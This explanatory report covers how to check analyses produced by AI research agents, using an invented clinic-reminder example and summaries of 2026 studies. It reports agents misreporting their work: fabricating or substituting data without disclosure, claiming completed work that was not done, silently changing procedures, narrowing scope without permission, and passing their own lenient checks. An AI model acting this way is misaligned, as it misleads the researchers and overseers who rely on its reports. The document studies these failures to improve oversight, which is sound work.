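# Checking the substance of analyses written by AI research agents

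## What does checking the substance of an AI agent's analysis involve?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a research task over many steps, running code and writing up the results. Checking the substance of its work means finding out whether the results are correct and answer the original question. Confirming that the code runs and that the report has all its parts is a separate check that usually takes much less time.

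### From request to report

In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a chatbot answers a query, while an agent breaks a goal into steps, calls databases and other tools, writes and runs code, and corrects some of its own errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, adds the condition that the system, not a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of the research. This matters for checking because nobody has approved those choices when the report arrives.

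Many of the choices an agent makes are small. *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (Pepinsky, 2026) describes a researcher asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, how education relates to political participation in a dataset. The agent loads and cleans the data, runs regressions, draws figures and saves publication-ready tables. If the researcher doesn't name a statistical model, the agent guesses, "usually correctly" in Pepinsky's experience. It also has to decide which rows to drop and how to combine the data tables, and a one-sentence request doesn't specify most of this.

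*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) uses "vibe researching" to mean delegating the labour of research to agents while a person steers. It describes a loop in which the researcher instructs the agent, the agent does the work and presents the result, and the researcher evaluates the result (the checking step) and redirects the agent.

The researcher has to evaluate the agent's report, its data products and its run record. Data products include cleaned datasets and files that assign patients to groups. The run record consists of the code, logs, intermediate files and transcript of actions that the agent leaves behind from its work. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (2026) describes a hospital study in which an agent working on the genetics of hypertension drafted the database queries that selected the patients, prepared the data files, submitted the genetic analyses and fetched the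 plots. The agent then produced a full manuscript draft and slides, with run identifiers for later audit. The study's team still had to review all of this work before using any of it in a publication.

Run records vary widely in content. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a thorough one, which includes the plans the agent committed before its experiments, a timeline of events, each claim with its evidence, every call to an outside service with the response, and a single script that regenerates the reported numbers without AI. Some commercial products now supply part of this by default. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) promises that every figure will come with its exact code and software environment, a plain-language description and the full message history.

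### Three questions

Someone who has all this material can check whether the work ran, whether the report matches the work, and whether the work answers the question.

Surface checks are automatic checks of form that show whether the work ran. They check that the files exist, the code finishes without an error, the tests pass, and a reported value appears somewhere in a log. A pass is much less informative than a failure, but the checks are worth running because they take almost no effort and a failure saves everyone from reading further.

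Checking whether the report matches the work means looking for errors in copying and labelling. The report might give an accuracy of 91% when the code produced 81%. It might also contain a misattributed number, which is a real value from the agent's files that belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the log for that value wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the value is there. Catching it takes a good run record and some patience, but often not much knowledge of the subject.

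Checking whether the work answers the question is harder. The most useful analysis of this problem is *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), which splits every check into a claim (what the author states), an artefact (the script or formal proof that a computer runs) and a verdict (what the tool returns). A well-tested statistics package makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it does not check whether the artefact matches the claim. If the script uses a different subset of the data from the one the author describes, then, in Eigner, Süli and Hollós's words, "the verdict is still correct, but about something else".

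Sometimes only the person who asked the question can clarify what it means. For example, a "missed appointment" might or might not include one that the patient cancelled an hour beforehand. An agent can write correct code for either reading, and the two may lead to different conclusions. In a small mathematical test, Eigner and colleagues split an ambiguous claim into its two readings, and their tools proved one and refuted the other.

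A semantic error occurs when the work runs and looks right but does not compute or show what the report claims. Examples include using the wrong rows, applying the wrong definition and misattributing a number.

### An invented example

Suppose a health service asks a research agent whether text reminders reduce missed clinic appointments. The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand. The example ignores chance and other differences between the clinics, which a real study would have to account for.

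Clinics that send reminders had 1,000 appointments, and patients missed 180 of them, or 18%. The other clinics also had 1,000 appointments, and patients missed 200, or 20%. The true difference is 2 percentage points.

During the analysis, the agent joins the appointments to a table of phone numbers, matching rows by patient. If a patient has two phone numbers, each of their appointments appears twice in the result. At the reminder clinics, this duplicates 400 appointments, 40 of them missed, so the agent counts 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 appointments and 180 + 40 = 220 missed ones. At the other clinics, every patient has one number, so the join doesn't change the counts.

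| | Appointments | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder clinics, true count | 1,000 | 180 | 18.0% |
| Reminder clinics, after the join | 1,400 | 220 | 15.7% |
| Other clinics | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

Duplicate rows don't always distort a rate, but they do here because patients with two numbers miss only 10% of their appointments, while the remaining patients miss 140 of 600, about 23%. The join counts appointments for patients with two numbers twice, which makes the reminders look more effective than they are.

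The mistake affects later figures in the report, which gives the difference between the clinics as 4.3 percentage points instead of 2. The report then forecasts 2,143 fewer missed appointments for every 50,000, which is the unrounded difference multiplied by 50,000. The true rates give 1,000. A manager deciding whether to pay for reminders would be relying on an estimate more than twice the real benefit.

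The report makes 40 numerical claims. Three are wrong (15.7%, 4.3 points and 2,143), and all three come from one line of code. The code ran without errors, and the report accurately copies the 15.7% from the log, where it is attached to the right clinics. But the health service had asked about the share of appointments that were missed, and the agent computed the share of missed rows in a table with one row for each combination of appointment and phone number. Anyone who knew that the reminder clinics held 1,000 appointments would be suspicious of a count of 1,400, but that count is in an intermediate file and not in the report.

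### Scoring a checker

Suppose a reviewer flags five of the report's 40 claims, and two of those five are among the report's three real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer finds, here two out of three, or 67%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are correct, here two out of five, or 40%. Low recall leaves errors in the report, while low precision means somebody has to spend time looking into false alarms, three in this case.

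Some tools certify claims instead of flagging errors, and their precision is the share of certifications that are correct. This measure can make a tool look much better than it is. A tool that approved every number it could find in the log would approve all 40 claims, 37 of them correctly, and so have a precision of 92.5% while catching none of the three errors.

Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors there are, which nobody knows in real work. Researchers who want to test a reviewer therefore often use seeded errors, which are mistakes they put into a piece of work on purpose, and count how many the reviewer finds. The reviewer can be a person or an AI reviewer, meaning a language model asked to find errors in the work or to grade it. The score measures how well the reviewer finds the kind of mistake the researchers thought to plant.

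### Why checking is the scarce step

Agents can now produce analyses faster than people can read them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University describe giving groups of coding agents a scope, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes. At three working days per item, checking all 53 would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The three-day figure is an assumption, and the two researchers suspect it is too low. Even at half that time per item, the review would take about 80 working days.

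In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) watched twelve Microsoft researchers in three teams try to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes with AI tools. They describe a "consumption bottleneck", in which output arrived faster than the teams could read it closely enough to catch substantively wrong claims. Observers logged 33 interactions with AI. The teams accepted one result outright and modified five. Observers recorded no decision for the other 27, but that may only be because they were busy. Stronger evidence is that two of the three teams described themselves as having "plowed ahead instead of vetting", though a 100-minute deadline might produce that behaviour with or without AI.

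Surveys cover more people in less detail. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of those who save time spend over a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46% spend over a quarter. The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented, and the figures cover every use of AI, not only agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% of 1,260 social scientists had adopted agents by February and March of that year.

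More than half of the time-savers spend a quarter of the saving or less on checking, which could mean that checking is quick or that people skip it. The survey data can't show which, so these figures aren't necessarily good news. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time saved should be counted over the whole workflow, up to the point where somebody uses the output. Counted that way, some of the time the writer saves is spent later by whoever finds the mistakes. Measuring only the writer's time also leaves out the effect of escaped errors, which are errors still in the work when someone uses it.

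Feng and Liu argue that simply assigning more people to read is not the answer, because the work most worth delegating is often the hardest to check, which they call verification asymmetry. Someone reviewing a 200-line script has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it, whereas the person who writes the script gains that understanding while writing. The effort grows with the length of the work and the depth of its reasoning, since a reviewer who skips a level can miss an error that later steps build on. Feng and Liu also argue that judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method.

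This argument comes from a perspective article, isn't based on measurements of reviewing time, and doesn't hold everywhere. In mathematics, a proof can be very hard to find but easy for a computer to check, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly. Some checks of data analysis are quick too. Retracing every step of the clinic study might take a day, while comparing 1,400 appointments with 1,000 takes seconds. But somebody has to think of making that comparison, and the people most likely to do so know the clinics and understand how joins affect tables. They could probably have done the analysis themselves. A narrower version of the argument therefore holds, because even when a check is quick, knowing which check to make takes much the same expertise as doing the analysis.

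An expert needs a record of what an agent did to check its analysis. Ding and colleagues organise their survey around the "verification gap", the difference between an agent completing a research task and anyone being able to verify its claims. Of the 24 runnable systems they examined, most of them built for computing and AI research, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run. These figures describe what developers published, so someone running an agent on their own machine may well have a fuller record than an outside reader.

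*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) uses the same term for the distance between scientific output and our ability to verify it, and projects that the gap could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. That projection extrapolates from the length of task an agent can complete rather than the volume of work that needs checking. It also assumes that human checking capacity stays fixed, although better tools could increase it.

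Another agent is the obvious choice for checking an agent's analysis. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's collection, agents found and fixed every known error before a person had looked at the work. But no person independently reviewed the same material, so Gusev and Bernal Neira cannot say how many errors the agents missed.

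## How can an analysis pass its automatic checks and still be wrong?

Surface checks test the form of an analysis, and most semantic errors leave the form intact. The clinic analysis, in which a join counted 400 appointments twice, would pass all the automatic checks that people commonly run on an agent's output, though each check does rule out some errors.

### Five surface checks, from weakest to strongest

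The weakest check confirms only that files with the expected names exist. A file can pass even if it is empty or left over from yesterday's run. The health service's report is in its folder, so it passes this check.

A format check confirms that a file has the right columns, the right types of number and about the right length, which catches truncated or garbled output. In the clinic table, every count is a whole number and every share lies between 0 and 100%, so 1,400 appointments would pass, as would 1,000. Format checks also sometimes reject good work. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that computed correct scores but saved them under non-standard names, which triggered false errors.

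The next check confirms that the code runs to the end, which rules out missing packages, misspelt column names and crashes. It does not detect the duplicated appointments because the database did what the code specified.

Checking that the code ran catches fewer failures as models improve. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) compares several generations of models on data questions and finds that execution errors decline with capability. Over 60% of the remaining failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from misreading the task, using the wrong table or metric, or joining on the wrong identifier. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the right files and analyse them, reports a similar pattern in 200 failures that its researchers sorted by hand. Crashes, timeouts and similar problems made up 12.6% of the failures of Kimi-K2.6, the weaker of two models, and 6.5%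 of GPT-5.5's. Wrong analysis logic accounted for 44% of GPT-5.5's failures, and trouble finding the right data for another 33%.

A test runs the code on an input for which somebody has already worked out the answer, and passing shows only that the code gives that answer on that input. Suppose the agent tests its clinic script on ten made-up appointments, two of them missed, with one phone number per patient. The script returns 20% and passes. Including a patient with two phone numbers could have exposed the error in the join, but anyone who thought to add one would probably have fixed the join already.

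The last check is the agent's statement that it has verified the result. That statement usually builds on the earlier checks, since the agent may have run its tests, opened the output and redone some of the arithmetic. In the clinic study, it might correctly divide 220 by 1,400, get 15.7% and report that the figure is confirmed.

### Why agents miss their own errors

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable agents' conclusions about their own work are. It tested ten command-line agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks with official graders. Language models read each transcript and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, ran the official grader on it, and compared the result with the agent's conclusion.

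The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check signalled an error, the solution really was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they caught. Of every 100 wrong first solutions, then, the agents noticed about 61, fixed about 30 and left about 70 wrong. (These are averages over ten agents, so multiplying them gives only a rough figure.)

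Only 52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct, so a reader of an agent's report can't rely on a pass. A pass is still some evidence that a solution is correct, because the other rates imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right. Repair rates ranged from 24% to 76% across the agents and closely tracked how many tasks each finally solved. All ten agents ran in the same software harness, which may partly explain why checking was nearly universal. The tasks were technical and had definite right answers, so an open-ended analysis could be harder to check.

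A likely reason for the misses is that the agent bases the test and the code on the same misunderstanding. If an agent assumes that each row of the joined table is one appointment, it will write code that counts rows and then a test that expects a count of rows, so the test will pass. Such a test can catch code that doesn't do what the agent intended, but not an error in the intention itself.

*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages. Its researchers identified 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code, checked every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but failed hidden tests. The main cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or partial implementation in another 24.3%. These percentages come from software development, so they may not carry over to data analysis.

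One simple precaution is to run a new test on the old code first, to confirm that it fails. A test that passes before the work has started gives no evidence about the work. In one group of 321 stages, the *FeatureArc* agents took this precaution only 23 times. After a failed stage, they also missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time, which is a problem in a data pipeline because each step uses the previous step's output without checking it.

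### Wrong joins, units and filters

Many semantic errors are mistakes in handling data, like the duplicated appointments. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, lists joins on the wrong key, groupings by the wrong columns, filters with the wrong boundary, rankings in the wrong direction and duplicates removed using the wrong subset or order. Code with any of these errors can still run to the end. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) traced wrong values returned by data agents and found that most came from using the wrong slice of data or drawing a wrong conclusion from documents or the web. Arithmetic was rarely the cause, so a reviewer probably won't find the error by re-adding the columns.

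An analysis can contain an enormous unit error and still look fine. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an agent system for cosmology, on eighteen astrophysics tasks. Fourteen of them required calling CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe. Rawat and Flek ran each of these tasks ten times in each of three set-ups and scored form and substance separately. To count as a successful execution, an output file needed at least two columns of numbers and had to cover 95% of the expected range with 95% of the expected points, but the values didn't matter.

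Without CAMB's documentation, the agent passed this format check in 62% of attempts, but its mean numerical accuracy was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about 47% of attempts, it set up the physics acceptably but still produced a wrong curve. With the documentation, it passed the format check in 96% of attempts, and its mean overall score rose to 0.85.

Despite that good average, the agent nearly always failed two of the tasks. In one, most attempts left out a single setting, which made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent correctly computed a quantity at each angular scale but then averaged the values into one number, when the task had asked for a curve. The documentation didn't cover the units or the final processing step for these quantities.

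The other four tasks were closer to real research, and the agent attempted each five times. In one, it had to estimate two numbers from supernova data, including the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding today. These data can't determine that rate without independent knowledge of how bright the supernovae are. The analysis assumed a value between 50 and 90, and the agent reported essentially this assumption as a measurement. Rawat and Flek also fault the agent for estimating the Hubble constant at all, which seems unfair, since they asked for it in the prompt. The agent's real failure was not mentioning that the data couldn't determine one of the two numbers.

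In another task, the agent's estimates of the mass of a galaxy's dark matter differed by a factor of almost 1,000 between attempts, and the agent never added a caveat. Running the task twice would have revealed that something was wrong.

The fourteen CAMB tasks used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The way the errors passed the checks is more relevant, because a curve that is off by a constant factor has the right columns and number of points whichever model produced it.

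### Leaked test data, unsuitable metrics and the best of many runs

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of a model, and a test set that they use only at the end. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set influences the model's development. The final score then no longer shows how the model would do on new data.

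Reporting the best of many runs has a similar effect. Suppose an agent tries 20 worthless ideas, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the report describes only a successful one, its conclusion is worthless even if the code is flawless and the number is easy to trace.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments on these problems in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the underlying models couldn't have memorised it. The systems had to develop a method for classifying strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

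To detect leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. An honest method could then score at most about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each did 20 runs. Neither used the test labels, but five runs of The AI Scientist v2 beat the ceiling, three of them with a score of 100%. In those five runs, the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too. The impossible scores revealed the substitution here, but in ordinary research nobody knows the highest score an honest method could reach.

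A metric can also fit the question poorly, as the share of table rows did in the clinic study. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether the systems would pick whichever metric gave them the higher score. They defined two equally valid accuracy measures. One gave more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower, and varied which measure the instructions listed first.

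The order of the list affected which measures Agent Laboratory reported. With the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and with the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted others, some of which it had devised itself. Neither system favoured the measure that made its results look better, but choosing measures this arbitrarily is as damaging as cherry-picking.

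In a separate experiment, researchers offered the systems 20 datasets of graded difficulty, under code names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory picked from the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices that came from the easiest group of datasets then rose from 18% to 47%.

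The selection experiment produced the most worrying result. Both systems use an internal AI judge to decide which finished experiment to take forward. The researchers collected 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A judge that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates. The table gives the share of 200 choices in each condition.

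| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the scores reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-trained candidate about half the time, apparently because that candidate had the highest test score. No model had trained on the test data, but the judges in the two systems were using test scores to choose which work went forward. A developer could fix this flaw by withholding the test scores from the judges. An agent working alone in a folder that contains the test data can read it unless somebody restricts access.

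### Doing less than the task required

Agents also run short of time or memory, or lack working software, and then do less work than they report. Yu and colleagues examined 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers across 12 fields. They found that 93% of the runs (28 of 30) executed robustly and that 17 had at least one methodological failure. At least 15 runs therefore executed robustly but still had a methodological failure.

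Sixteen runs were incomplete. In one, the agent tested only one of three configurations, skipped the required comparisons and still claimed a full validation. In six runs, the agent changed the procedure without reporting it. In one of these, the agent was supposed to start from a pretrained model, but the download failed, so it trained a new model from scratch. This made the comparison with the original paper meaningless.

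Five runs dropped the method itself. One of the papers described a system that retrieves documents and uses a language model to write an answer from them. The agent couldn't get the language model to work, so it used an exact-match text lookup instead, which reached the expected scores without any training. In four more runs, the agent's code was right but the experiment was too small. The original paper had set out to show the advantage of a design called U-Net, but at that scale simple networks outperformed it, so the conclusion was reversed.

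These counts come from the group's own auditing tool, ABE-Ralph, which classed a run as clean only if it passed every check. The researchers also switched off parts of the tool to see which mattered. The average score for the work, originally 44.2 out of 100, fell by 0.7 points without the comparison of final numbers and by 5.5 without the check that the experiment's logic matched the paper. This fits the idea that matching numbers offer little protection against shortcuts, but the evidence is weak because the score also covers completeness and reliability and doesn't count the errors each check caught.

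Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report four attempts to have agents write a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed, and one recurring problem was what they call "implementation drift under execution pressure". In computational biology, *BixBench3* (2026) has separate labels for runs that analyse fewer samples than the prompt specified, runs that replace the required method, and runs that fill the output with dummy values, which pass the file, format and execution checks if they are in the right column.

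### A right-looking answer with the wrong explanation

An analysis can also produce a real result and explain it wrongly. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulator of a light detector buried in ice. Two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, cause flashes of light as they pass, and the agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times distinguish one kind from the other. Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models, using prompts that ranged from an open question to a full formula.

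Three of the five Claude episodes with the open question contained the same mistake. The agents measured what share of the light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each flash. At a distance of 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst.

The agents' own data showed the opposite. Within the first nanosecond, the detector received 37% of the light from muons and only 17% of the light from electrons. The 92% came from defining the window as the first quarter of the flash's total duration. An electron event produced about eight times as many detected photons as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. Those late photons lengthened the flash, so most of the light fell in its first quarter. If the explanation had been right, the method should still have worked at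 25 metres, but there both particles produced only about four photons per event and the measure gave 51% for each.

Eulig found results that looked right but had wrong explanations in four of the 20 Claude episodes and three of the eight Gemini episodes. When the prompt supplied the correct formula, all five Claude agents applied it properly and noticed where it became unreliable. In another condition, Eulig planted a false hint, and all five Claude agents rejected it based on the evidence. However, one of them then defended its preferred measure with claims that its own tables contradicted.

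Eulig proposes using the explanation to predict what happens under a condition the agent didn't use to support it, then comparing the prediction with data. For example, if electrons produce a sharper burst at 10 metres, one could test whether they also do so at 25 metres. This check flagged four of the seven cases. The other three, the episodes with the badly defined window, required a recomputation with a measure already known to work, which may not exist in new research. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so seven out of seven is not a detection rate. The study also covers only one simulator, and one person did the classifying. It shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

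### What run records and runtime checks can catch

Many of these failures leave evidence in the run record that the finished paper omits. A paper that reports only the best of five experiments can look the same as one that reports the only experiment run. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much the record helps by asking an AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether research projects contained flaws. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws (poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, metric misuse and selective reporting), half with the flaw and half without. Where a flaw was rare or absent in the systems' own output, they inserted it.

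The reviewer was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The share of flawed projects it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%, presumably because the code shows how the data were split.

The even mix of flawed and sound projects makes the reviewer look more useful than it might be in practice. With that mix, about 72% of its flags would be correct. If only one project in ten had the flaw, the same error rates would make fewer than a quarter of its flags correct, and somebody would have to investigate the false ones too. The case for keeping the logs and code is still strong, because without them the reviewer had almost no evidence to use.

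Checks made while the agent is working can also miss errors. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent with its own verification loop, had scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent had delivered a wrong answer with no sign of failure. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so every row in one list was paired with every row in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

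The paper's remedy, a system called RADAR, makes the agent submit each operation in a structured form that names its inputs and outputs. The system records known facts about each table, such as its columns, row count and values, and checks each proposed operation against them before running it. It rejects a merge of the two rankings until the agent specifies how to pair the rows. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the actual values. It rejects such a filter only when it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a partial preview might appear further down.

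Across 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405, with both systems running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR didn't achieve this 29% reduction by leaving more tasks unanswered, since it gave no answer on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. RADAR's silent errors rose to 377 when its runtime checks were switched off, and to 409 without the component that finds and inspects relevant data before the analysis begins. Finding and inspecting the data first therefore seems to matter at least as much as the checks.

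RADAR helped most with errors in combining and reshaping tables, which fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in choosing the data or the scope of the analysis fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is to be expected, because a rule can detect that a filter value doesn't exist, but whether the agent chose the right population depends on what the person asking meant.

The duplicated appointments would probably also get past RADAR's rules. The rule against unpaired merges wouldn't apply because the agent specified that rows should be paired by patient, and the diagnostics for empty results wouldn't start because the join returned plenty of rows. The system would record that 2,000 appointments went into the join and 2,400 rows came out, but the agent or a person would still have to notice the difference and understand why it matters.

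## How often do finished analyses by AI agents contain errors?

Published error rates for agents' finished work range from about 2% to more than 80%. The rates vary mostly because researchers counted different things as errors, graded more or less strictly and tested different agents. In a large October 2026 test of whole papers, 84% failed a check of basic research integrity.

### 135 papers from nine agents

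Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, collected 15 unpublished research ideas. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed them as follow-ups to their own work in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea, 135 in total. The agents started from the original paper, its code and its data, and had no time limit.

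The scientists also stated what a follow-up had to contain, and the researchers turned those requirements into checklists. Integrity required that a paper contain no fabrication or unverifiable claims. For example, every number had to be traceable to the logs. Completeness required that all the necessary files and records be present, and sufficiency required that the work reach the standard the scientist had set. A paper had to pass every item on a checklist to meet the condition, and the agents knew all the requirements in advance.

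No paper met all three conditions. Only one was complete, none was sufficient, and 114 failed on integrity. An honest and accurate paper can still miss a scientific target (83 papers did) or lack a required record such as a timestamped plan, so the absence of passing papers doesn't mean that every paper contained errors. The number of integrity failures comes closer to a count of papers with errors. A paper could fail in several ways, so the columns below add up to more than the number of failing papers.

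| Integrity failure | Three best agents (45 papers) | Other six agents (90 papers) | All 135 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 7 | 61 | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 0 | 15 | 15 |
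| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 84% is an average, and results differed widely between agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, which included Claude Opus 5 and three open-weight models, never passed. Readers therefore need to know which agent wrote a report before applying the 84% to it.

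Four of GPT-6 Astra's papers failed, but the breakdown lists only two flags for it, one for a false claim of completed work and one for using held-out data. At least two of the failures therefore have no listed reason.

### How far to trust the grades

GPT-6 Astra both wrote and judged the papers. It graded each paper four times, with access to the code and logs, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. Because the same model did both jobs, it may have missed the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

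Lee and colleagues tested the judge in two ways. First, they compared its four gradings on a sample of 52 papers. These gave the same integrity verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. Second, they asked the original scientists to criticise three anonymised agent papers for each idea. The judge's assessments matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. The checklists covered 94% of the 133 general weaknesses the scientists also listed, and the judge's assessments matched the scientists' on 83% of those covered.

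This is decent support for the sufficiency result but much weaker support for the integrity result, because the scientists weren't asked about integrity. Comparing criticisms also can't reveal cases where the judge fails something a scientist would have accepted. The gap between 11 clean papers and none looks too large to be grading noise, but the exact figure of 114 could well change under another judge.

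### A checker that reported 41 of 41

One of Claude Fable 5's papers shows how an agent can miss unfinished work. The agent planned to test four families of kernel functions at two settings, 6 and 7. The script that launched its experiments included those families only at setting 7, so four planned runs never started. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every run had finished, but it took the list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the plan had 45.

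The agent kept relying on this checker in its later reviews. The checker and the work shared the same mistake, as happens when an agent writes tests from its own misunderstanding of a task. The remedy is for somebody to count the runs in the original plan, which takes a minute or two and no knowledge of kernels.

Lee and colleagues read 64 run records by hand and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but only documented it or settled for a weaker solution. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the efficiency target and had done worse than the baseline on three further materials, then based the paper on those results. In 21 records, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission.

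These counts are probably weak evidence about the best agents. The 64 records come from a set of 105 papers, the number seven agents would produce, although the description mentions all nine agents. The accompanying text also describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with a paper that passed the integrity check, which was presumably true before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

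The analysis of running time has the same problem. Its text gives one measure of association as −0.302, but the current table gives −0.324. Such errors are misattributed numbers from an earlier version of the study, and they don't change the conclusion. According to the table, agents that ran longer on a given idea tended to score lower, mainly because the slow agents were also the weak ones. Comparing different papers by the same agent removes that effect, and the association then almost disappears (−0.02 for integrity, on a scale from −1 to 1), so a long run is not a sign of careful work.

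### Questions that researchers had already answered

Two other tests from 2026 used research questions that people had already answered, with answers the agents hadn't seen. Both tests were far smaller, but people examined the agents' work closely.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors then reviewed the AI-written papers as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

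The lower-scoring paper was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals contained no usable signal. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". Checking the paper's numbers wouldn't expose this error, because the conclusion wouldn't follow even if every number were correct. The other reviewer objected to experiments that seemed chosen after the fact and to a measure that might be circular.

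Kirgis and colleagues also went through the logs and code, and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and supplied a script to reproduce all their results. Five times, a subagent (a helper to which the main agent delegates work) invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers, and it caught all five before the final draft.

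The agents were worse at acting on larger criticisms. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Repeating the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced similar weaknesses.

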